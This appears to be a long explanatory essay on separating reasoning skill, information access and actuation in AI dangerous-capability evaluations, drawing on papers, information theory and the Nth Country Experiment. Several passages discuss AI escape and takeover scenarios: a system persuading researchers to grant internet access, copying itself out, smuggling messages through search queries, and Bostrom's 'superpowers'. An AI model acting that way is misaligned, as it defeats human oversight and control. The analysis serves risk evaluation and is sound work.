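# Separating reasoning skill, information access and actuation in AI dangerous-capability threat models

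## What reasoning skill, information access and actuation mean

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. Government institutes run similar tests, and the results affect what companies release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Even when a system scores highly on such a test, whether harm follows depends on how well it reasons, what it knows or can find out, and what it can do in the world. A system can be strong in one of these and have almost none of another.

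A case from the 1960s, with no AI in it, shows how the three can be separated. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb using only published literature. A third, Robert Selden, joined the following year. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with modest resources could do the same, and named the project the Nth Country Experiment. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, supervisors communicated with the physicists only in writing so that their facial expressions couldn't give hints. By December 1966 Dobson and Selden had a final draft report on a plutonium device, and in April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", but nobody built the device. The project estimated that producing the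 plutonium would have required a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, at about $60 million, and a staff of several hundred.

The physicists were highly skilled (the laboratory put them in the top quartile of American physics PhDs) and had a good library, but they had no means of making a bomb. Their library was also incomplete. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that nothing in the public record shows the design would have worked. Livermore's reviewers ran calculations with computer codes that the physicists did not have, got different numbers, and thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The claim that the design would have worked rests largely on Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague told him the bomb would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. American and Soviet designers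 trusted their own weapons because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of test explosions. The three physicists had no such data, and would have lacked it even with ample plutonium.

### The three factors and the vocabulary of testing

Reasoning skill is how well a system draws correct conclusions and makes workable plans from the information it has. Information access is what a system knows or can find out from its training, documents that someone supplies, search, and feedback from the world, such as the result of a test explosion. Actuation is a system's means of changing the world, which can be software permissions, money, machines, or people who act for it.

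Reasoning skill is judged against the information a system has, so a planner who sends a courier to a locked door has not reasoned badly if nobody had mentioned the lock. A rough test for which factor is missing is to supply one and see whether the failure goes away. If a document fixes the failure, the system lacked information. If the plan was sound and only needed someone to carry it out, the system lacked actuation. If the failure persists after both kinds of help, the system probably lacked reasoning skill. The test is rough because a weaker reasoner needs a longer and more explicit document, and a long enough document contains the reasoning as well as the information.

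These factors matter as parts of a threat model, which describes step by step how an AI system and an actor could cause a specific harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) builds threat models by describing possible attackers and their motives, a practice taken from cybersecurity, and then asking what an attacker would gain from the AI. This identifies which abilities would raise the risk of severe harm, and at what level. A dangerous-capability evaluation then tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that matter to the threat model.

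Such a test depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training or more computation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through explicit training. If a model is poorly prompted, a low score may mean that the capability is latent or that it is absent. Elicitation can also make the three factors harder to separate. An evaluator who adds web search to get the best out of a model also changes its information access, so the higher score measures the model and the web together.

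Uplift is the improvement a person gets from using a model, compared with the same person without it. The comparison needs a baseline, and Bengio and colleagues give internet access without AI as an example. A person with internet access already has a great deal of information, so any uplift over that baseline has to come from something that search alone does not provide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* compares how organisations use the term differently. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage is close to the AI Safety Institute's but does not include a method of measurement. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to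 the next rather than a change in human performance.

Propensity is a system's tendency to do something, as opposed to its ability to do it. For example, a model that declines to write malware may still be able to write it.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, is an attempt to separate what an AI system can do from what its surroundings allow. The paper, published by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research in November 2023, starts from an AI system's effects on the world and works backwards through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities and its affordances, the paper's term for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system. These depend in turn on the system's internal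 structure, its training, the computing power and data that went into it, and the security and governance around it.

Affordances do the sorting. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities lie in between: what it can do now, plus what it could do with any further affordances it is in a position to obtain. The sets nest:

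contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A trained chatbot saved on a disk that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A system that could browse the web but has no connection has the absolute capability to browse, but not the contextual one. In the paper's third example, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse, it can navigate to a calculator and get the right sum, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities. Browsing gives the model access to the answer without improving its arithmetic, and the model needs only enough skill to know where to look. A list of reachable capabilities is therefore a poor guide to reasoning skill, although it may be exactly what someone estimating risk wants to know.

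Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal" in a figure caption, meaning that either can change without the other. While a system trains on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously, but its affordances remain limited to outputting a prediction for the next batch of data. Connecting a finished model to the internet widens its affordances without changing the model. They conclude that a proposal to widen a system's affordances should trigger an audit, just as a jump in capability should.

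The body of the paper qualifies the caption's claim of orthogonality. Very capable systems are attractive to thieves and may be able to copy themselves out of the developer's control, so the authors expect that capability and affordances may become correlated at high levels of capability. They also imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside is a terminal on which it talks to researchers. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to give it internet access. Both points are compatible with orthogonality as a claim about definitions, since height and weight are different quantities even though tall people tend to be heavier. But they give evaluators who measure capability and affordances separately a reason not to assume that neither influences the other.

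The term "affordance" is a problem for threat models because it combines information access with actuation. Internet access, the paper's standard example, lets a system read a chemistry journal and also place an order with a chemical supplier. An evaluator who reports that a model had "internet access" has not said which of these it could do. Sandboxing, which means cutting a system off from the outside world to make it easier to control, often removes both at once, so if performance drops inside the sandbox, evaluators cannot tell which one the system needed.

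Sharkey and colleagues also count some information as part of a system's absolute capabilities rather than its affordances. They define an AI system to include the trained model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation) and any retrieval database from which the system draws text, so changes to any of these count as changes in absolute capabilities. In their example, adding documentation for hacking software to the system prompt increases the system's absolute capabilities. If the same documentation is on a public website and the system is given a browser, its affordances increase instead. Sharkey and colleagues want both changes audited, with good reason, but a reader interested in what information the system can use has to look under both categories.

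Other authors use "affordances" differently. Google DeepMind's researchers use it for what an AI offers a human attacker, rather than what the world offers an AI. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework for AI agents, counts the language model itself as one of the affordances and uses "capabilities" only for the actions an agent can carry out. The term has also entered regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists affordances, separately from training compute and user access, as a possible trigger for a new evaluation.

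### Why a capability claim always assumes conditions

All of this assumes that "the model can do it" is a clear statement, but the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that it usually leaves something out. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin may have this ability and still fail in a badly lit room or with only two seconds per vase. He may also succeed without the ability, either because he has seen these same vases with their labels and remembers the answers, or because the forgeries happen to be the battered ones and he is sorting by condition.

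They propose, in short, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which this holds reliably across many test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X.

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that doesn't imply it has a will. The output should change when someone alters the question in a way that matters, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it also answers 57 if the user changes 23 to 24. It wasn't trying to add, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can.

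The phrase "some set of background conditions" matters most for threat models. For Kevin, the conditions are lighting, time, and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, the way software picks words from the model's output, any tools, and any filter on what the user sees. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function alone and count everything else as conditions, which is a narrower boundary than the one Sharkey and colleagues draw. A model with a hacking manual in its prompt is the same model in more favourable conditions under the narrow boundary, but a more capable system under the wide one. Harding and Sharadin call the choice largely conventional, which seems right, but two evaluators can agree on every observation and still disagree about whether "the capability" changed, because one counts the manual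 as part of the system and the other counts it as a condition.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a content filter that blocks every harmful output removes a model's deployment-specific ability but leaves its generic one, much as a person can break a vase in general but not while it sits in thick bubble wrap. This distinction is close to the one between absolute and contextual capabilities, and in both cases the ability comes back if someone steals the model without its filter. Training a model to refuse, on the same account, mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if such training worked so perfectly that no prompt could ever draw out an attempt, most people would say the ability had gone, though the model might still have it under their definition. They suggest an amendment that would also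 require some action practically available to the model that would lead to success.

Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, which matters for safety claims. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds. To show that the ability is absent, the evaluator would have to rule out every set of conditions, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet. Sharkey and colleagues also conclude, from a different argument, that behavioural tests can reveal an ability but cannot conclusively show that it is absent.

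Evaluators can at least state the conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, build on Harding and Sharadin and list what an evaluation should specify: the identity of the system, including its version and any fine-tuning, and its operational context, meaning the form of access, settings, tools, computing budget and hardware. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) goes further and writes the conditions into the score. The paper concerns models that handle images as well as text, and tasks that depend on the results of earlier tasks. It defines capability on a task X as

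Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

or, in words, the probability that the model succeeds at X when the experimenters put the prerequisites, A, into state a. With nothing supplied, the score is the model's natural capability. With correct prerequisites supplied it is the intrinsic capability, and with false ones the resilience capability. Suppose a model scored 40% with nothing supplied and 90% with the right prerequisites in hand (the numbers are invented). Most of its failures would then come from what it brought to the task, and few from the task itself. Someone who heard only "40%" could easily conclude that the model was bad at the final step.

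### Hard cases

Facts stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, count as information access. Sharkey and colleagues would put them under absolute capability, but we separate them from reasoning skill because recall and reasoning can give the same answer to one question and different answers to the next. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems, so its marks on them were poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also note that an auction house could happily employ Kevin if it only ever handled vases he had seen. Recall is similarly enough for an attacker whose problem has a published solution, but not for one who needs something new. Stored facts also matter for safeguards because, unlike a library, they remain available when the model is disconnected from outside sources. Methods are harder to classify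 because training stores those too. A particular recipe that someone could hand over in writing counts as information, and a general ability to work things out from whatever is available counts as skill, though some cases will fall near the border.

Using a web browser counts as information access when the operation reads something and as actuation when it changes something. Khoo and colleagues make part of this separation by listing internet search apart from business transactions and from computer use, the ability to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They also observe that one tool may permit many actions. A connection to GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, lets an agent read other people's proposed changes, which is information access, and commit changes of its own, which is actuation. The separation is slightly imperfect because even a search query sends words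 to somebody else's server. A system could in principle use queries to smuggle a message out, in which case they would also count as actuation.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the Nth Country report, was describing it when he told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer. Tacit knowledge counts as information access, but documents convey it poorly. People gain it mainly through feedback, by trying, failing and having someone experienced watch. A model that has read every protocol may still lack it, and checking for this requires laboratory trials rather than written tests. When a skilled technician carries out a model's plan, the technician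 supplies the know-how as part of the actuation, and the model's own information access does not increase.

A person whom a system persuades to act also counts as actuation. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors, "and the people looking at them", in the same sentence as robotic actuators. Persuading someone draws on reasoning skill and on what the system knows about them, but the person's actions, such as plugging in a cable or posting a parcel, are a means of changing the world. A chatbot with no tools therefore has some actuation as long as somebody reads what it writes and may act on it.

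The case is different when the person wanted the harm from the start. Someone who asks a model for help with an attack already has the intention, and probably has the means to act on it, such as a car and a bank account. Because the user provides the actuation, with the model as adviser, the threat model has to consider what the two can do together. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish this from what a model can do alone: inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot create malware by itself.

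## How the three factors combine to produce harm

The danger a model and its user pose together depends on how their reasoning skill, information access and actuation combine. The same gain in reasoning skill can increase that danger greatly or not at all, depending on the other two factors.

### An agent as a decision process

AI researchers usually describe a system that perceives and acts as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems into AI from operations research. The world is in some state that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the new state produces the next observation. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under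 Partial Observability* (2025), which applies the model to planning by language models, defines it by seven components:

(S, A, Z, T, O, R, γ)

S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions and Z the set of observations. T is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. O is the probability of each observation, given the new state and the action that led to it. R is a reward, which scores outcomes against the agent's goal, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Because the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing z, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

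b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is the probability of each new state before the observation, and the factor O then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely. A policy, π, maps the belief to the next action.

Information access corresponds to O, together with the agent's initial belief and its knowledge of T. Actuation corresponds to A and to T itself, which determine what the agent can attempt and what follows from each attempt. Reasoning skill is how well the agent updates its belief and chooses its actions.

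Suppose a courier has to enter a building with two doors, only one of which is unlocked. The courier doesn't know which one and has time to try only one. No strategy can succeed more than half the time. A tip that is right 80% of the time raises that limit to 80%. A courier who ignores the tip still gets in 50% of the time, and one who takes it to mean the opposite gets in only 20% of the time. Reasoning skill can therefore change the success rate by up to 60 percentage points, but it cannot raise it above 80%. A better tip could, and so could more actuation, since a courier with time to try both doors gets in every time, even without a tip.

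The same holds for any POMDP. The available observations and actions limit the success rate that even the best policy can achieve. Better reasoning brings an agent closer to that limit, but only more information or more actuation can raise it.

This framework applies to language models with some adjustments. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) represents reasoning and acting as separate terms. The model first samples a reasoning trace from π(· | g, o), where g is the goal and o the observation, and then samples an action given that trace. Only the action goes to the environment. But the same network produces the trace and the action and also stores facts, so π contains some of the agent's information as well as its skill.

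The actions available to an agent may also change as it proceeds. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) compares a navigation task, which has a small fixed set of actions, with a web task in which the available actions depend on the current state. An agent that finds a password on the web can then take more actions. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of reachable capabilities includes these later actions, but a list of the tools an agent starts with does not.

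### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose one step of an attack succeeds only if the system reaches a sound plan, has the facts that the plan needs, and has some means of carrying it out. If these are independent and have probabilities r, i and a, the step succeeds with probability

p = r × i × a

In an invented example with reasoning skill r = 0.2, information access i = 0.5 and actuation a = 0.1, the step succeeds 1% of the time. If a new model raises r to 0.9 and the other two stay the same, the success rate rises to 4.5%. That model would score 90% on a planning test in which the evaluators supply the facts and nobody has to carry out the plan. Treating that score as the chance of a successful attack would overstate the chance twentyfold.

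With actuation at 0.8 instead of 0.1, the same gain in reasoning raises success from 8% to 36%. The new model multiplies success by 4.5 in both cases, but it adds 28 percentage points at the higher actuation level, compared with 3.5 at the lower. A developer that judged the improvement harmless while actuation was low would have to repeat the calculation after connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

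Multiplying the three probabilities is always correct if each is conditional on the earlier ones, so that the chance of having the facts is multiplied by the chance of a sound plan given those facts, and then by the chance of carrying out that plan. An evaluator who measures the three factors separately and multiplies the scores also assumes that they are independent. That assumption fails if reasoning skill raises the other two, for instance because a better reasoner searches more effectively and is more persuasive. If the new model's stronger reasoning also raised information access (i) to 0.8 and actuation (a) to 0.2, the chance of success would be 14.4%, about three times the 4.5% calculated by assuming independence.

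Multiplying the averages also fails when resources are correlated, and an actor with a good library is more likely to have a good laboratory. Suppose half of all actors have i = 0.9 and a = 0.2, and the other half have i = 0.1 and a = 0. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, which with r = 0.2 give a success rate of 1%. But the well-equipped half succeeds 3.6% of the time and the other half never succeeds, so the actual average is 1.8%.

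The formula also covers only one attempt. A system that made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if every attempt fails because the system lacks the same fact, the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first, unless the system learns from its failures what it is missing.

### Multiplication, weakest link and substitution

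The three factors can also be combined in ways other than multiplication. Under a weakest-link rule, the lowest factor sets the result, as a factory's slowest machine sets its output. Under this rule, r, i and a are better read as the share of the work each factor can support than as probabilities. Under a substitution rule, one factor can replace another. If an attacker can either derive a needed fact, with probability r, or look it up, with probability i, the chance of getting it is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − i), but the attacker still has to act on it.

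The table applies each rule to the same invented numbers, with i = 0.5 and r rising from 0.2 to 0.9.

| Rule | Formula | Result when a = 0.1 | Result when a = 0.8 | Value of a small gain in r, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | r × i × a | 1% → 4.5% | 8% → 36% | i × a |
| Weakest link | min(r, i, a) | 10% → 10% | 20% → 50% | 1 if r is lowest, otherwise 0 |
| Substitution | [1 − (1 − r)(1 − i)] × a | 6% → 9.5% | 48% → 76% | (1 − i) × a |

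Under the weakest-link rule, better reasoning (r) does not increase harm while actuation (a) is 0.1. When a is 0.8, harm rises one for one with r until r reaches 0.5, where information access becomes the limit.

Multiplication and substitution give the same gains in the table only because i is 0.5. With i = 0.9 and a = 0.8, the gain in reasoning raises success from 14.4% to 64.8% under multiplication, but only from 73.6% to 79.2% under substitution. Good documents make reasoning more valuable if the attacker needs both, and less valuable if either is enough. Whether a stronger model adds much to the risk from a well-documented weapon therefore depends on which rule is closer to the truth, and that can vary from step to step. The Livermore physicists could try to derive what the open literature left out, but they would still have needed plutonium to build a weapon.

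### Limits from information theory and control theory

Mathematicians have proved some limits on how far one factor can make up for another. Blackwell's ordering concerns information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can do at least as well with it. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give the modern form of the theorem. Write each source as a table κ of the probability of each signal in each state. Then κ₂ is at least as good as κ₁ for every purpose if and only if

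κ₁ = λ · κ₂

where λ is a garbling, a random scrambling of the signal that takes no account of the true state. If a messenger reverses the courier's tip one time in ten, the version that arrives is a garbling of the original. It is right 74% of the time instead of 80%, and no use of it can beat the best use of the original.

Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way, because neither is a garbling of the other. The source that carries more information can also be the less useful one. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, one signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and another carries about 0.31, but a decision-maker's expected payoff is 3/8 with the first and 1/2 with the second. The first signal mostly identifies a state in which no action yields a payoff.

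Blackwell's theorem implies that deleting documents from a model's library cannot raise the best achievable performance on any task, since the reduced library is a garbling of the full one. It also implies that an evaluator cannot always rank a chemistry textbook against a live sensor by "information access" without naming the task. But the theorem assumes a decision-maker who knows how signals relate to states and uses them perfectly. A real model may do worse with a longer document if it overlooks the line that matters. In Blackwell's sense, any conclusion that a model computes from a signal is a garbling of that signal and adds no evidence about the world, though a real reasoner may find the conclusion far more usable than the signal. The debate over what a superintelligence could do with little evidence depends partly on this difference between having evidence and being able to use it.

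Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of different moves available. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, derived it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a game played on a table. One player, D, picks a row. The other, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants the same outcome every time. If no outcome appears twice in any column, R cannot keep the number of different outcomes below the number of rows divided by the number of columns. With nine rows and three columns, at least three outcomes remain. In logarithms,

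V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V is variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His information is limited to the 576,000 bits of intelligence his signallers can deliver each day, and his actuation to the 360,000 bits of orders he can dictate. Since the enemy's movements can total ten million bits a day, either limit alone rules out complete control, however good his judgement.

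If the environment absorbs some disturbances by itself, the right-hand side falls by a further amount K. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using two actions, moving more or moving less. An AI system with few actions may therefore still be harmful. It would struggle to hold a delicate process steady against many kinds of fault, but an attacker may need only one bad outcome and have no disturbance to cancel. Defenders resemble Ashby's regulator more closely than attackers do, because they have to keep every outcome acceptable against many kinds of attack. Counting a chatbot's possible texts gives no useful limit either, because the number is astronomical and most differences between texts have no effect.

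A third result puts a figure on feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control as a reduction in entropy, the uncertainty about a system's state in bits: a fair coin has one bit, and a coin already lying heads up has none. Their bound, as they state it more exactly in the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X; C)

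The left side is the uncertainty that a controller removes when it can observe the system before acting. ΔH(open, max) is the most uncertainty it could remove with the same actions but without observing, from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the information it gathers about the system's state, X. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

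Their example is a single binary digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a controller can either leave alone or flip. Without reading the digit, the controller cannot make the result any more certain. If it reads the digit perfectly, it can make the result 0 every time, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 20% of the time, the controller can remove only 0.28 bits. A controller that could reset the digit to 0 regardless of its value would not need to read it at all.

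Touchette and Lloyd divide control into estimation, decision and actuation, which correspond closely to information access, reasoning skill and actuation. Their bound has no term for the quality of the decision, so better decisions bring a controller closer to the bound without moving it. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow, the bound also requires the controller to gather at least as many bits per step as the instability adds, so even a perfect planner with only one early measurement would lose control.

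The bound applies to one action at a time. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions separately, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) also describes the result as a one-step limit. Touchette and Lloyd call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control, but control also requires more. The number of bits a system obtains is a poor measure of harm, since the answer to "did the password work?" carries at most one bit and may decide whether an attack succeeds. Nobody can calculate these entropies for an epidemic or a power grid, so the bound can't be used to quantify what an AI system could do. It does give a reason to ask where the system would get its measurements in any proposed catastrophe.

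### A test with eight cells

Finding out which combination rule holds for a particular task takes an experiment, because none of these limits shows it. In a factorial test, the experimenter sets each factor to a low or a high level and runs the same task under every combination. Three factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The table shows the result the multiplication rule would give in each cell, using invented numbers.

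| Information | Actuation | Success with weak reasoning (r = 0.2) | Success with strong reasoning (r = 0.9) | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0.5 | a = 0.1 | 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| i = 0.9 | a = 0.1 | 1.8% | 8.1% | 6.3 |
| i = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | 8% | 36% | 28 |
| i = 0.9 | a = 0.8 | 14.4% | 64.8% | 50.4 |

Better reasoning adds 22 points on average, but that average describes none of the four rows well. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. With poor information, high actuation adds 24.5 points to the gain from reasoning (28 − 3.5), and with good information it adds 44.1 (50.4 − 6.3). The 19.6-point difference between these is a three-way interaction.

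An experiment with fewer conditions would start with all three factors low and raise one at a time. Here it would show gains of 3.5 percentage points for reasoning, 0.8 for information and 7 for actuation. Adding these gains to the starting rate predicts 12.3% success with all three raised, but the true figure is 64.8%.

The pattern across the cells also helps to identify the rule. Under multiplication, better reasoning multiplies success by 4.5 in every row, so the interactions disappear if the experimenter compares ratios instead of differences. Under substitution, the gain from reasoning shrinks when good documents are available. Under the weakest-link rule, the gain is zero wherever another factor limits success.

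Setting each factor's level separately is difficult. The experimenter would replace a live web connection with a read-only copy of the web, and grant permission to send orders or run commands as a separate condition. Even then, an order form returns information in its confirmations and error messages. A stronger model also usually knows more facts as well as reasoning better.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) shows how part of this can work by separating an agent's policy into contributions from the base model and the scaffold, the software that manages prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls. It treats tools as part of the environment. Every configuration has the same tools, so differences in performance must come from the model or the scaffold. This design holds actuation constant without measuring its effect, and it doesn't separate the base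 model's reasoning skill from its stored knowledge.

Rare successes increase the number of runs needed. An experimenter would need roughly 3,400 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a cell with a 1% success rate from one with a 1.8% rate at the 5% significance level. That many runs is manageable for a software task, but hardly for one that needs a laboratory.

### Why two safe components can be unsafe together

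The interaction between two components can create danger even when neither shows any alone. Suppose one software agent can read a water company's network map but cannot send commands, while another can send commands but does not know which machine controls the pumps. Neither agent can deliberately stop the pumps alone, but they can do it together if they can exchange messages.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point with three capabilities: u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can never reach f, so each is safe by definition. Combining the two agents' capabilities meets the rule's requirements and produces f. The proof depends on the rule requiring both capabilities, because if either were enough to produce f, a check on each agent would have caught the problem.

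The proof takes a few lines, and Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Computer security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless-looking privileges. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often tools combine into something dangerous. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods.

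One of the paper's theorems implies that each added capability brings diminishing returns, but the three-capability example contradicts this. An agent with no capabilities gains only u₂ when u₂ is added, while an agent that already has u₁ gains both u₂ and f. A developer who expected diminishing returns would be least careful about adding the last missing capability, which is the step that creates the danger.

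Spera proposes listing the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then checking whether any group of agents together has all the capabilities in one of them. The check can only be as reliable as its list of rules, and twenty capabilities already have more than a million possible combinations. The group may also include people. A chatbot that can only plan an attack and a user who can only carry one out might each pass a test of what they can do alone.

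## Can enough reasoning replace missing information and physical reach?

Some writers on AI risk think that an intelligent enough system would need very little data and hardly any means of acting, because it could work out or obtain whatever it lacked. If they are right, disconnecting a model from the web or from laboratory equipment protects people less than it seems to, and evaluators could judge danger mostly from reasoning skill. The limits from information theory and control theory rule out a literal reading of this view, since no reasoner can extract evidence that its observations don't contain. But those limits don't settle how much evidence ordinary observations contain, or how easily a clever system could get more.

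### The argument and its premises

The best-known statement of this view is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that transmits about one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. The bits form a grid of numbers, which people study for ten years before a second grid arrives. By the fifth grid, their theory of the senders' universe correctly predicts what they will see.

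The humans conclude that they are living in a simulation, which puts them in the position of an AI whose makers have badly underestimated it. They persuade the senders to give them internet access, then break into servers and pay someone to mix vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the equivalent of proteins, which assemble into microscopic machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast.

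The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more systematic account of the means of acting. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. One can lead to another. For example, a reader in the guide's discussion suggests that hacking or business could bring in funds, and that an AI with plenty of money and no more than human powers of persuasion could probably get human researchers to help it.

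Together, Yudkowsky and Bostrom give an argument with five premises:

1. Observations contain far more information about the world than people extract from them.
2. A strong enough reasoner could extract much of that information with a feasible amount of computation.
3. It could then design things that work, with little trial and error.
4. It could turn a narrow channel, such as text on a screen, into money, equipment and people who act for it.
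5. It could do all this before anyone stopped it.

Yudkowsky's story is less extreme than this list suggests. The humans infer the senders' physics from very little data, but they read the senders' physics papers before they build anything, and the senders' own laboratories make the proteins. Their reasoning gets them access to the senders' experiments and equipment but doesn't replace either. This matters for safeguards because a system that needs outside information or equipment must get it through a channel that someone may be able to monitor or close.

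### What a few observations can show

Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data available limits what anyone can learn from it. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so n bits can single out one hypothesis from at most 2ⁿ equally likely ones. This limit still allows a very small amount of data to distinguish among many hypotheses, since 22 bits are enough to pick one out of four million. He concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

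titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits have no bearing on the question. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records a great deal of data and shows nothing. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but with a force of only about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them several billion times as hard. titotal estimates that gravity would move them about one ångström, the width of an atom, in ten seconds. By Newton's formula the distance is about ten times that, but a webcam would miss it just as completely.

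A viewer who knew nothing about the Earth would see two apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which counts slightly against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the viewer would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples was out of shot. It would fit the footage equally well to suppose that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a heavy ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

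Bayes' rule shows why more thought doesn't help here. For two theories A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If general relativity and Newton's theory predict the same pixels, seeing those pixels doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a reasoner favours simpler theories by halving a theory's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, and general relativity takes 100 more bits than Newton's theory (an invented figure). General relativity then starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely and stays that way until an observation distinguishes the two.

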